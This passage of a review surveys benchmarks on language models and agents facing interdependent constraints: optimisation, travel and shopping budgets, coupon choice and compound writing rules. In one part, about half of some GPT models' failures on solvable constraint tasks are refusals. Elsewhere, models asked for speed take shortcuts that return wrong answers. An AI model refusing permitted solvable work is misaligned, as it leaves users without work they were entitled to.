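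GPT-4o's wrong answers on inverted colouring also suggest that it was solving the familiar problem, since about 41% of them were optimal answers to the ordinary colouring problem. Nobody made this kind of comparison for the greedy rules. The pattern is specific to colouring, as almost none of the wrong inverted answers for the knapsack and the travelling salesman solved the ordinary version. On the hard knapsack set, inverting the problem even raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 18% to 36.7%, and Duchnowski and colleagues could not determine why.

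Both explanations can be true. In its survey of earlier work, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) concludes that models remain fragile when constraints interact strongly, when the search is deep, and when the wording departs from familiar templates. Greedy choice would fail when constraints interact strongly, but a model can also fail there for other reasons.

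### Newer models and direct answers

Tests on newer models have mostly measured how good the answers are, not whether they match a greedy rule. *ConstraintBench* (February 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 200 optimisation tasks to solve directly. The main difficulty was finding an answer that met all the constraints, which Claude Opus 4.6 did on 49% of tasks. Valid answers typically reached 89% to 96% of the best possible value, but only 8.5% to 30.5% of all answers were both valid and close to optimal.

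These results don't settle whether the models behave like greedy algorithms. A greedy algorithm that checks each step against the constraints, like those in EHOP, would have produced more valid answers. But a planner that chooses greedily without looking ahead could easily run out of valid options, as the trip planner does after choosing flight A for a traveller who must stay near the museum. The high quality of the valid answers doesn't identify the method either, since *ConstraintBench* notes that getting within 5% to 10% of the optimum is often easy once a valid solution exists.

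A training experiment from June 2026 tests the cause more directly. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to fill a knapsack one step at a time. In one version, the model received a reward only for the finished knapsack. In another, a solver worked out the best result still reachable after each step, and training favoured steps that kept a better result within reach. If the model's problem was choosing items that looked good immediately, this second kind of training should have helped.

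Feedback on every step helped on the knapsack problem, where the share of optimal answers rose from 1.95% to 10.45%. The share of valid answers hardly changed, so the gain came from better choices rather than fewer broken rules. But on a second task, assigning people to roles, the share of optimal answers was about 9% with either reward. Feedback on every step also gives the model more to learn from, whatever its original mistake was, so the knapsack result is only weak evidence that the model had been greedy.

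### Shortcuts in the code that models write

Models can also solve a problem by writing a program, which makes a greedy shortcut easier to identify because researchers can read the code. Wang, Song and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 this way in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (May 2026), using 100 problems with 4,577 instances in total. For each problem, a model wrote one program that had to work on every instance. One prompt asked only for a correct program, and the other also suggested ways to make it faster.

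The request for speed produced a median speed-up of only 3% to 12%, made many instances slower, and sharply reduced correctness on some of the problems. Wang and colleagues call this the *heuristic trap*. In plain Python, models sometimes replaced a complete search with a local approximation, which may return a good answer without checking whether a better one exists. When they used a solver, they sometimes added limits they had not checked. In the trip example, a limit excluding flights above $200 would rule out flight B and with it the only feasible plan with the near hotel.

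The harm from such shortcuts is clearest in DeepSeek-V3.2's results. When the prompt asked for speed, the model's plain Python programs returned an answer on 56.8% of instances, up from 47.8%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 29.1% to 29.5%. Almost all of the additional answers were therefore wrong. When the model wrote code for a solver through Python, its share of correct answers fell from 43.9% to 36.5% if the prompt asked for speed.

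The stronger models mostly avoided such large losses. With plain Python, GPT-5.3-Codex stayed at about 63% correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 60.6% to 64%. These averages over all the problems can hide large losses on a few. The study shows that a request for efficiency can lead a model to take shortcuts, but not that models prefer greedy methods when nobody asks for speed.

In September 2026, Villuri and colleagues described a different failure. They asked an unnamed commercial model to write a program for managing a power cut. The program had to help hospitals treat as many patients as possible by deciding which surgical teams got power and in what order crews repaired the grid. These decisions depend on each other, because a team can't operate during an outage. The model wrote correct data-handling code, but its four optimisation routines each ignored the others' decisions.

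In this example, the elements chosen separately are whole routines. Even if each of the four searched its own options thoroughly rather than greedily, the combined plan could still schedule surgery in a hospital without power. The example is closer than EHOP to the case of the agent that picks a flight and a hotel separately. But it is a single anecdote, and Villuri and colleagues ran their measured experiments on an older open model, Qwen2.5-72B. In those experiments, repeatedly running the code and feeding the results back to the model raised the score on this task from 0.511 to 0.694. The same method nearly doubled the score on a travelling-salesman task, which they class as having no such dependence between routines, so the gains don't show that linked routines were the main difficulty.

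The best recent evidence against a general greedy tendency is *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, August 2026), which tested models on managing stock, controlling queues and choosing which products to offer. Decisions interact in all three problems. For example, stock ordered today affects how much a shop needs to order next week. With a single plain prompt and the ability to run Python code, the strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, matched or beat the best methods from recent research papers on almost all the instances. It did so even when it had to write a general algorithm before seeing the instances, and it did much better than models released less than eight months earlier.

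Baek's models could test their code before answering, so the result is weak evidence of how they would choose if they had to answer directly. The problems were also fully specified, whereas in the power-cut task the model had to work out that four routines belonged to one problem. This may be why it failed at something that looks easier than designing a new algorithm.

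## How do agents fail when travel and shopping choices share a budget?

A travel or shopping agent has to find its options before it can combine them, so its failures are harder to classify than those on a knapsack problem written out in the prompt. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of such agents, contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent searches about four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and its finished plan has to stay within a total budget and follow commonsense rules, such as never repeating a restaurant. GPT-4 got 0.6% of plans fully right, and every other model got none. Systems built around a model have since done much better. For requests with five or more constraints, *HiMAP-Travel* (March 2026) reports 36.8% for its team of cooperating agents and 2.1% for ReAct, a standard method in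 which a single model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It attributes 45% of ReAct's failures to the budget.

### High scores, few correct plans

DeepPlanning, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in January 2026, has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. Each travel task requires a minute-by-minute schedule with itemised costs, and each shopping task requires a filled cart.

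Zhang and colleagues start each task with a simple trip or a themed set of products, then add the user's preferences. Next, they add obstacles that the agent can discover only by searching, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day. Finally, they adjust the database so that the task has exactly one best solution.

The obstacles in the shopping tasks include coupons that make the total lower when the agent picks a more expensive item. If the only difference between the earlier $290 and $310 carts were a $40 shirt in the first and a $60 shirt in the second, an agent that picked the cheaper shirt would miss the coupon, and the shopper would pay $30 more.

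GPT-5.2 at high effort averaged 85.8 out of 100 on the composite travel score but got 35.0% of travel plans fully right. The composite is the average of two scores. One gives equal credit for each of eight kinds of commonsense requirement, including opening hours, travel times and correct arithmetic. The other gives full credit if the plan meets all the user's requests and none otherwise. GPT-5.2 scored 88.5 on the commonsense part, so its average plan failed about one of the eight kinds. A single overlapping appointment makes a whole plan count as wrong, so the 35.0% is weak evidence of how well the model handled money.

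The shopping score is closer to a test of joint choice. A cart counts as correct only if its products exactly match those in the best cart, so an agent fails if it picks one wrong product, even when the total fits the budget. The score doesn't include coupons, so a coupon mistake affects it only if it changes what the agent buys.

Accuracy fell from the first shopping level to the third for all three models that Zhang and colleagues compared. The second level adds requirements such as a price range for the cart, and the third adds coupons. But the harder levels also contain more constraints, so we can't tell whether the links between items caused the decline.

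Some of the early shopping failures may also have come from errors in the benchmark. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues changed several shopping tasks and corrected the answer key. The share of correct carts then rose from 54.2% to 61.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.6% to 38.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off.

Newer models have also improved unevenly on the revised leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.5% of travel plans fully right, compared with 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on. On shopping, it got 56.2% of carts right, only slightly above Opus 4.5's 51.4%.

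### Why mutually exclusive coupons are difficult

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, August 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, looks at coupons more closely. It tests 11 agents on 291 tasks, with thinking on and off. In each task, the agent must choose several products that suit each other, such as the parts of a small gaming computer, given a budget and five or six coupons. Unlike DeepPlanning, the benchmark accepts any suitable basket. A program works out the cheapest legal way to use the coupons on the agent's basket, then checks whether the agent found it.

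Some of the coupons can be combined freely, so the agent can simply add each one that applies. But about 70% belong to a group from which the shopper may use only one. The agent has to compare the coupons in such a group, and the right choice can depend on coupons outside it. Under the benchmark's rules, fixed discounts come off first, and percentage discounts apply to what remains. Suppose a $200 basket comes with a coupon for $50 off and a choice between 20% off and $38 off:

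| Coupons used | After fixed discounts | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% off | $200 | $160 |
| $38 off | $162 | $162 |
| $50 off and 20% off | $150 | $120 |
| $50 off and $38 off | $112 | $112 |

On its own, the 20% coupon saves $2 more than the $38 coupon, but it saves $8 less when the shopper also uses the $50 coupon. An agent that compares the first two before considering the $50 coupon therefore picks the 20% coupon and overpays. An agent makes the same mistake when it books the cheapest flight before looking at hotels.

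Li and colleagues found that agents rarely missed coupons that they could combine freely. Most mistakes involved exclusive groups. With thinking off, agents picked a worse coupon from a group in 15% of cases and skipped a group altogether in another 15%. With thinking on, these rates fell to 8% and 7%.

Coupon mistakes are some of the best evidence that agents fail to compare combinations. The agent receives the coupon terms with the request and can see the prices of the products it has chosen, so it doesn't need to search for more information. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 used a legal set of coupons in 88.3% of tasks but the cheapest set in only 39.2%. With thinking on, the figures were 96.6% and 94.2%. Arithmetic errors could explain part of the gap, because an agent may compare the right combinations but get a sum wrong.

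The benchmark looks for the best coupons only for the cart the agent has already proposed, so it doesn't test whether agents choose products and coupons together. An agent that bought the $40 shirt would pass this check because no coupon applies to its $290 cart, even though the more expensive shirt would have made the total lower.

### What thinking changes

With thinking on, 10 of the 11 agents used coupons optimally in a larger share of tasks. The table shows five agents, with thinking off and then on. The first three columns of figures are percentages of tasks, and the last is the average number of calculator calls per task.

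| Agent | Optimal coupons | Budget met | Overall success | Calculator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.2 → 94.2 | 61.9 → 86.3 | 14.4 → 61.2 | 1.25 → 1.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.4 → 93.8 | 82.8 → 87.3 | 35.7 → 50.2 | 7.04 → 1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.6 → 91.1 | 73.5 → 80.1 | 21.3 → 49.5 | 3.06 → 1.11 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 15.5 → 56.0 | 53.6 → 72.9 | 3.1 → 17.5 | 1.79 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.3 → 27.1 | 74.6 → 63.2 | 12.4 → 5.2 | 4.21 → 1.19 |

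GPT-5.5 gained the most, and its 61.2% was the best overall result. Qwen3.6-27B was the only agent that got worse at using coupons. Li and colleagues suggest that it relied too much on its own reasoning instead of the calculator, since its calculation errors rose as its calculator calls fell. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro also cut their calculator use sharply, and all three improved. Cutting calculator use probably hurts only models that can't calculate reliably without it.

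Overall success is a poor measure of planning because it also requires the agent to choose products that suit the request, explain the purchase clearly, and state every price correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking off passed all the coupon and budget checks on 75.9% of tasks, but its overall success rate was 11.3%, largely because its explanations met the standard on 19.6% of tasks.

On DeepPlanning, thinking raised the share of fully correct travel plans from 0.4% to 35.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.7% to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's tool calls per travel task fell from 79.5 to 72.9, so it didn't improve by gathering more information. Qwen-3.5-Plus did slightly worse with thinking, dropping from 26.3% to 25.0% in travel and from 48.9% to 46.7% in shopping.

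Thinking made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5's shopping on the benchmark's original tasks, where 45.8% of carts were correct with thinking off and 45.0% with it on. With the revised tasks and answers, thinking raised the share of correct carts from 46.0% to 51.4%.

Better results with thinking turned on don't prove that a model had been choosing each item separately. Thinking lets a model write out alternative combinations, but it also lets it reread the request, check opening hours or correct its arithmetic. The coupon results are more informative on this question than the travel results because little else can go wrong when an agent applies known coupons to a known basket.

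### Judging a set of products as a whole

Products may need to complement each other even when money is not a problem. Someone taking up the guitar needs a guitar, a tuner and strings, so an agent that returns three excellent guitars has still left out the tuner and strings.

*RecoAtlas* (Aouali, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) tests this with records of what real customers bought or rated highly. Each test starts with three to seven products from one customer's activity within a week. GPT-5.6 checks that the products serve a common purpose and writes a matching request. The agent then searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of products and proposes a set of the same size. Its score is the share of the customer's products it finds.

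GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest agent tested, found 14.6% of the products in musical instruments and 28.5% in video games, although it may have had an advantage because GPT-5.6 also wrote the requests. The agents may still have built good sets despite these low scores, since many other tuners would have suited the new guitarist just as well. Thinking raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on musical instruments from 9.2% to 11.6% but made little difference to Gemma 4 31B.

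Aouali and colleagues gave agents search tools trained on customer behaviour, which helped them find many more of the products that customers had chosen. But these sets did not clearly score higher when a language model rated how relevant the products were. A set can therefore be rated as relevant without matching what people buy together.

The main score also counts each matching product separately. To judge whole sets, Aouali and colleagues trained another model to score all the products together and used its score as a reward in reinforcement learning. For clothing, this raised the share of products found from 1.11% to 1.95%, compared with 1.30% when rewarding individual matches. For musical instruments, rewarding individual matches worked better, with 10.4% against 9.0%. Aouali and colleagues suggest that the whole-set reward helps most when exact matches are too rare for the agent to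 learn much from them.

RecoAtlas tests whether products go together, but it doesn't impose a shared budget. An agent could do well on it and still overspend.

### How many failures come from separate choice?

Zhang and colleagues annotated 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on, 80 in travel and 60 in shopping. Global optimisation errors were the most common kind, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. These figures count individual errors, and an attempt could contain more than one.

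The travel figure covers a broad category that includes errors such as repeated restaurants, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the errors involved money, so we can't tell from it how often separate choices broke the budget. The shopping figure is more relevant because its category mainly covers missed combinations of products and coupons. But the categories don't show whether the agent considered other combinations or went back to change an earlier choice, so we can't tell whether it never compared carts or compared them badly.

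Agents sometimes miss a budget by spending too little. ComboShoppingBench states a budget as an upper limit, a range or an approximate target such as "around 300 yuan", and it scores an approximate target as having both a lower and an upper limit. Agents met upper limits 85% of the time but approximate targets only 49% of the time. The basket was too cheap in 36% of the 88 tasks with an approximate target, which accounts for about 32 of the roughly 73 budget failures in an average run. These agents had probably read the target as a maximum, and comparing more combinations would not have corrected that.

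Failing to search for something matters more when the information is scattered. In *LifePlanner*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to plan outings using map data and about 200,000 social-media posts and comments. On the hardest tasks, the agents found on average 64.6% of the information they needed, and 40.2% of their answers passed. Their reasoning scored 86.4% for faithfulness to the database, which suggests they seldom distorted what they found.

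Agents sometimes failed even after finding the information they needed. In one case that Dong and colleagues describe, the agent planned the shortest route between several shops without considering which would close first. The shared resource in that case was time, not money. The benchmark doesn't isolate shared budgets, and Dong and colleagues don't count how many failures came from combining choices poorly and how many from missing evidence.

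TREK gives the clearest breakdown of failures because its scoring program checks each requirement separately. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, the strongest of their 15 agents, got only 46.2% of the 533 solvable trips fully right. The table shows how often four of the agents failed each requirement, as a percentage of the tasks to which it applied.

| Requirement | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next-80B |
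|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the budget | 5.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 56.7 |
| Use only real flights, hotels and other entries | 5.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 40.0 |
| Allow enough travel time | 13.3 | 50.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| Meet the traveller's unstated needs | 53.7 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 91.2 |

The budget was a minor problem for GPT-5.6, which failed mainly on unstated needs, such as suitable facilities for a family with children. Most of these needs are local constraints, because an agent can usually check them in the record of a single hotel, attraction or rental car. The budget could still have contributed to these failures if the agent rejected a suitable hotel because it cost too much, but the scores don't show how often that happened.

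Some of these failures may also reflect the benchmark's assumptions about what travellers need. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that no survey supports the exact lists of facilities they assign to each type of traveller. The lists are the same for every agent, so comparisons between agents are fair, but a real family might have been happy with a hotel the program rejected.

All 15 agents failed on travel time more often than on budget. They could look up the exact minimum time for any journey with a free tool, so missing information probably doesn't explain most of these failures. Qwen3-Next-80B used the tool on 95.6% of tasks and still failed on travel time in 93.8%. The higher failure rate on travel time fits the earlier point that a planner must track more than a single remaining total to follow a schedule. But a trip also has many journeys and only one budget, so agents have more chances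 to get a travel time wrong.

GPT-5.6 was also good at recognising impossible trips, giving the correct reason for refusing 97.0% of the 267 that had no solution. In 89 of the 267, the budget was too small. Even if all of the model's mistakes had been in that group, it would have handled about nine in ten of those trips correctly.

The different success criteria in TREK and DeepPlanning help reconcile their results. TREK accepts any plan within the budget, and an agent can often find one by choosing cheaper options until the total fits. DeepPlanning's shopping tasks accept only the best cart, which an agent may miss if it never tries a more expensive product that earns a discount. The strongest models differ between the two benchmarks, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that capable agents now stay within a shared budget much more reliably than they find the best way to spend it.

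## How much of the failure does the number of constraints explain?

A plan can fail simply because it has many requirements, even if no choice affects any other. If a model meets each of *k* constraints independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.95, that is 77% for 5 constraints, 60% for 10 and 36% for 20. Small gains in reliability matter a lot when there are many constraints. Raising *p* to 0.99 increases the chance of meeting all 20 from 36% to 82%.

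If the number of constraints alone explains the failure, each added constraint reduces joint success by the same factor, and coupling, greedy choice and failure to backtrack play no part. This prediction is close to the observed result on at least one real planning task. GPT-5.2 met 88.5% of DeepPlanning's eight kinds of commonsense requirement, so it should meet all eight in 38% of plans (0.885 to the eighth power). A fully correct travel plan also had to meet the user's requests, which GPT-5.2's plans did about 83% of the time. That lowers the predicted share of fully correct plans to 31%, compared with an observed 35.0%. A model can therefore meet most requirements but get most plans wrong without having any special difficulty combining choices.

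### Two assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same as constraints are added. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the same writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, such as a length limit or a required word. In one set of results, 57.4% of answers followed all five instructions and 21.3% followed all ten. If each instruction had stayed equally easy to follow, doubling the number of instructions would have squared the success rate, giving 33%. The actual rate was lower, so the individual instructions must have become harder to follow.

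Constraints may become harder to satisfy as their number grows because they restrict each other, as a length limit and a list of required words can. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested rules that did not affect each other. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Accuracy still fell as the number of rules grew, and the model could handle only about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so its exact limit is a poor guide to those of current models, but the experiment shows that the number of constraints can cause errors even when the constraints are independent.

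The formula also assumes that failures are independent. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models had to make a series of correct cuts using a manual. They succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut. If the cuts were independent, they would have succeeded 31% of the time with five, but they succeeded 52% of the time. A team that had worked out how to communicate for the first cut could use the same method for the others. These rates are rough because there were only nine attempts per model at each version of the task.

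The share of plans that meet every constraint is lower than the formula's value when each added constraint makes the others harder to meet, and higher when plans that meet one constraint are more likely to meet the others.

### Up to twelve writing constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the largest test of this account, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which was run on 15 models. Each task requires a text that meets 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 kinds. For example, a model might have to write about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" or any word longer than eight letters. A program checks every constraint, which avoids the serious errors a language-model judge can make. When GPT-4o judged the answers to Harada and colleagues' ten-instruction tasks, it passed 65.7% of them instead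 of 21.3%.

The average pass rate for a single constraint in a task with *k* of them closely follows

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

Each added constraint therefore lowers this average by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to tasks with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The share of answers that met every constraint fell much faster, to under 4% at nine constraints. For the strongest model, GPT-5.5, this share dropped below 50% at seven constraints, and for 12 of the 15 models it dropped below 50% at three or fewer.

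Structural constraints, such as an exact number of sentences, lost twice as much of their original pass rate per added constraint as rules about particular words or letters did. Models still avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time. The number of constraints therefore doesn't measure how much work each one takes to track.

Vasileva measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraints, where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means the two constraints always fail together. The mean was 0.067. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, and that the collapse comes from multiplying the success rates on individual constraints, not from constraints interfering with each other.

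Planning before writing did not help. Three models received a prompt to plan first, and control runs had the same token limit but no such prompt. The pass rate for individual constraints declined at almost the same speed with and without the prompt. The number of constraints a model could handle increased or decreased depending on the model, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse. One model followed the planning instruction only 56% of the time, but the other two always did.

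Raising the token limit had a larger effect. With the higher limit and no planning prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's joint success first fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Some of the decline that seemed to come from adding constraints was therefore caused by the limit on response length.

### Where the formula and the results disagree

At eight constraints, the average pass rate per constraint was 40.7%. If failures were independent and every model had this rate, all eight constraints would hold in 0.08% of answers. The observed share was 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

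Part of the gap comes from averaging over strong and weak models. Suppose one model meets each constraint 70% of the time and another 10% of the time, for an average of 40%, and that all failures are independent. Raising 40% to the eighth power predicts that less than 0.1% of answers meet all eight constraints. But the stronger model meets all eight in 5.8% of its answers and the weaker one almost never does, so the actual average is 2.9%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar effect when models attempt problems repeatedly: success follows one law on each problem and a different one when averaged over easy and hard problems.

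The study's results for each model make it possible to remove this effect, by applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging:

| Pass rate used in the formula | Share of answers meeting all eight |
|---|---|
| Average over all models, with eight constraints | 0.08% |
| Each model's own rate, with eight constraints | 1.5% |
| Each model's own rate, with one constraint | 15% |
| Observed result | 5.7% |

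Averaging raises the prediction from 0.08% to 1.5%, mostly because of GPT-5.5, which met individual constraints 80.2% of the time. The higher prediction is still about a quarter of the observed result. The third row gives the prediction if constraints were as easy to meet in a group of eight as they are alone. The observed result lies between these two predictions because constraints became harder to meet in a group, but failures also clustered.

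The clustering also appears within single models. In five-constraint tasks, Claude 4.7 Opus met individual constraints 80.2% of the time, so the formula predicts that it would meet all five in 33% of answers. It met all five in at least half. For GPT-5.5 in six-constraint tasks, the formula predicts 40%, and the model met all six in at least half.

Constraints can fail together for several reasons. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on solvable tasks were refusals, and a refusal usually breaks many constraints at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its final answer as instructed in only 47% of responses. For the rest, the program checked the whole response, often including the model's reasoning, so most constraints failed. This is probably why Gemini's pass rate for whole tasks, 39.4%, was so close to its rate for single constraints, 42.1%. Some constraints also depend on the same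 feature of the text. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule that sets the number and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a given word.

These clusters are compatible with the low average correlation. Vasileva took the median across models for each pair, which hides a few models whose failures cluster strongly. Weak correlations across many pairs can also have a large combined effect. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair would raise the chance of meeting all eight constraints from 0.08% to about 0.5%.

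The study's comparison of actual success with the rate predicted for independent constraints has a flaw. The two should match for tasks with a single constraint, but the study reports actual success 26 percentage points above the prediction. The prediction seems to use pass rates averaged over tasks of all sizes, which are too low for the smallest tasks.

The number of constraints therefore broadly explains why, in this benchmark, joint success falls sharply while success on most individual constraints declines slowly. But it doesn't predict the joint success rate well, even for a single model.

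### What the screening removed

The benchmark uses a program to reject combinations of constraints that it identifies as impossible. For example, the program rejects a task that requires exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each, because those sentences need at least 60 words. It rejected about 32% of combinations with four constraints, 82% with eight and 98% with twelve. The larger tasks that remain are therefore unusual, because their constraints fit together easily enough to pass.

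Screening removes outright conflicts, but it can leave constraints tightly coupled. With a 60-word limit, the task in the example would pass screening, but every sentence would need exactly ten words. Larger tasks have more pairs of constraints that can restrict each other this way, so coupling, and not just the number of constraints, could explain some of the fall in individual pass rates. The correlations can't rule this out, because two constraints can make each other harder without failing on the same answers.

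The constraints also all apply to one text, and the model doesn't choose among listed options that share a budget. In the trip from the first section, the $1,000 limit is the only constraint on the choice of flight and hotel, so *k* = 1. The formula doesn't distinguish between forgetting that limit and failing to compare flights and hotels together. The null result for planning has the same limitation, because planning may help a model compare hotels before it picks a flight even if it doesn't help the model count words.

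### Constraints that appear during the task

Users often mention requirements only after seeing a plan that breaks them. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 307 household tasks that work this way. An agent asked to remove the wrinkles from a suit might suggest an iron, then learn that the house has none or that the user worries about high-heat tools. The agent revises its plan until the plan meets every constraint or the agent stops making progress.

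The tasks come in three versions, with about 21, 41 and 80 hidden constraints on average. Performance fell as the number of constraints grew. GPT-5, the best of ten models, succeeded on 67.75% of tasks in the middle version. Success also required a panel of language models to rate the plan as safe, effective and practical, among other things. GPT-5 found a plan that met every constraint in 89.58% of cases, so about two-thirds of its failures were plans that met the constraints but scored too low.

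Liu and colleagues tested whether agents were forgetting constraints by listing every revealed constraint again at each turn. The share of plans that broke no constraint typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but overall success rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. Forgetting explains some of the broken constraints, but most of the remaining difficulty seems to be finding a good plan once the obvious tools are ruled out.

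These results don't separate the effect of the number of constraints from the effect of their timing. The three versions vary the number, but all of them reveal constraints gradually, and the main experiments never show the agent the same constraints from the start. Plan ratings also tended to fall over successive turns, as agents had more constraints to follow and a longer conversation to read. Tasks that an agent solves early drop out, so the later turns contain the harder ones. And since an agent can rewrite its whole plan without penalty, the benchmark doesn't test what happens when an agent learns about a budget after paying for a flight.

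Two other studies compare timing more directly, with different results. Kutomanov summarises SEQUOR, a test in which models had to keep following constraints over a 50-turn conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint, more than 38% with several given together, and more than 40% with several introduced one after another, so the number of constraints mattered much more than their timing in this test. In *SWE-IF* (2025), which adds instructions to coding tasks, models followed the same instructions better when they received them over several turns than all at once. A likely reason is that they could revise the code for each new instruction instead of having to fit everything together in one pass.

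## Does interdependence between constraints cause failures beyond their number?

A plan with many constraints can fail even when its choices don't affect each other, but interdependence could cause further failures. To test this, researchers need to vary the interdependence while keeping the number of constraints fixed, and few studies have done so.

### What a clean test needs

Suppose a manager has to put each of four meetings, A to D, in the morning or the afternoon, which gives 16 possible schedules. The table shows three sets of rules the manager might have to follow.

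| Version | Rules | Number of rules | Valid schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A in the morning; B in the morning; C in the afternoon | 3 | 2 |
| Linked | A and B in the same half of the day; B and C in different halves; C and D in the same half | 3 | 2 |
| Separate, with more rules | The three separate rules, and also: A online; B in English; C without slides | 6 | 2 |

The first two versions have the same number of meetings, rules and valid schedules, but in the linked version, moving meeting A forces the manager to move the other three. If a model does worse on the linked version than on the first, coupling is the likely cause. If it does worse on the third than on the first, the cause is the number of rules, because the extra rules don't affect when any meeting takes place.

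A good test also has to keep the wording equally easy, since "A and B in the same half of the day" takes more effort to read than "A in the morning". The number of valid plans matters too, because guessing succeeds more often when many plans are valid. Rules can also be more tightly coupled than the linked rules here, which form a chain that a planner can follow without backtracking. A fuller test would include rules that form loops.

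Most planning benchmarks change the number of constraints and their interdependence at the same time, because their tasks grow by adding activities. Including a museum in a day trip adds its opening hours and visit length, but also travel from the previous activity and to the next.

The nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) have the same problem, because each has a single difficulty setting, and raising it can increase the number of possible states, the length of the solution or the interactions between constraints. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of puzzles with five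 disks (31 moves) but only 8% of those with eight (255 moves). Utsho and colleagues hypothesise that an abrupt collapse in accuracy points to pattern matching instead of genuine reasoning, but a constant error rate per move can also produce such a collapse.

### Sightseeing with fixed appointments

ByteDance released the *WorldTravel* benchmark (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 to test how agents handle tightly coupled constraints. Its 150 tasks ask an agent to plan a visit to Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona or Florence. The hard constraints all concern time: entry slots, opening hours, minimum visit lengths, and travel between activities with a margin for queues. The benchmark also closes some slots and reduces the number of tickets, often until only one itinerary works.

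GPT-5.2, the best of the ten models, produced a feasible itinerary for 32.67% of the tasks when it received the information as text. Five people with graduate-level education scored 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks. Missing information doesn't seem to explain the gap. On another set of 30 tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 36.67% whether or not it was given every relevant time in advance. With the times provided, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved one more task, and Doubao-1.8-Pro solved three fewer.

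Average feasibility across the models fell from 36.3% for tasks with 6–7 hard constraints to 18.3% with 8–9, 3.4% with 10–11 and 3.1% with 12 or more. GPT-5.2 held up better than the rest, but still fell from over 40% to 13.5% once tasks had 10–11. If each constraint had stayed as easy to meet as in the smallest tasks, the average would have fallen only to about 19% at 10–11, so individual constraints must have become harder to meet. Coupling could be the cause, but Kutomanov's word-replacement rules also became harder to follow as their number grew, even though they didn't interact.

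WorldTravel measures coupling by the number of activities with a fixed entry time, from none to five. This number does not predict the results. In one experiment, the developers supplied all the times for 30 tasks, chosen because each had five fixed-time activities. GPT-5.2 scored 36.67% on these tasks, no lower than its overall score. The five models in the experiment averaged 18.0% on these tasks and 17.3% on the whole benchmark.

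One possible reason is that a fixed appointment can make planning easier by removing a choice. If each of five sights has only one open slot, the planner doesn't have to choose when to visit them. The measure counts appointments but doesn't capture how much each one restricts the others.

The 30 tasks probably include many with fewer than ten hard constraints, since the average for larger tasks was only about 3%. If so, the number of appointments doesn't simply rise with the number of constraints, and the developers could compare tasks with the same number of hard constraints but different numbers of appointments. They don't report this comparison.

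Another of the developers' experiments comes closer to changing only the number of constraints. The average task has about 15 constraints, and five or six of these concern prices and the choice of hotel. When the developers told the models to ignore them, GPT-5.2 solved one more task out of 150, Gemini 3 Pro four more and GPT-5.1 five more. Only Doubao-1.8-Pro improved a lot, from 8.67% to 18.00%. Distraction by the extra requirements was therefore not the main reason the other three models failed. But the feasibility score never included those requirements, so the experiment doesn't show how the chance of success falls when a plan has to meet more constraints.

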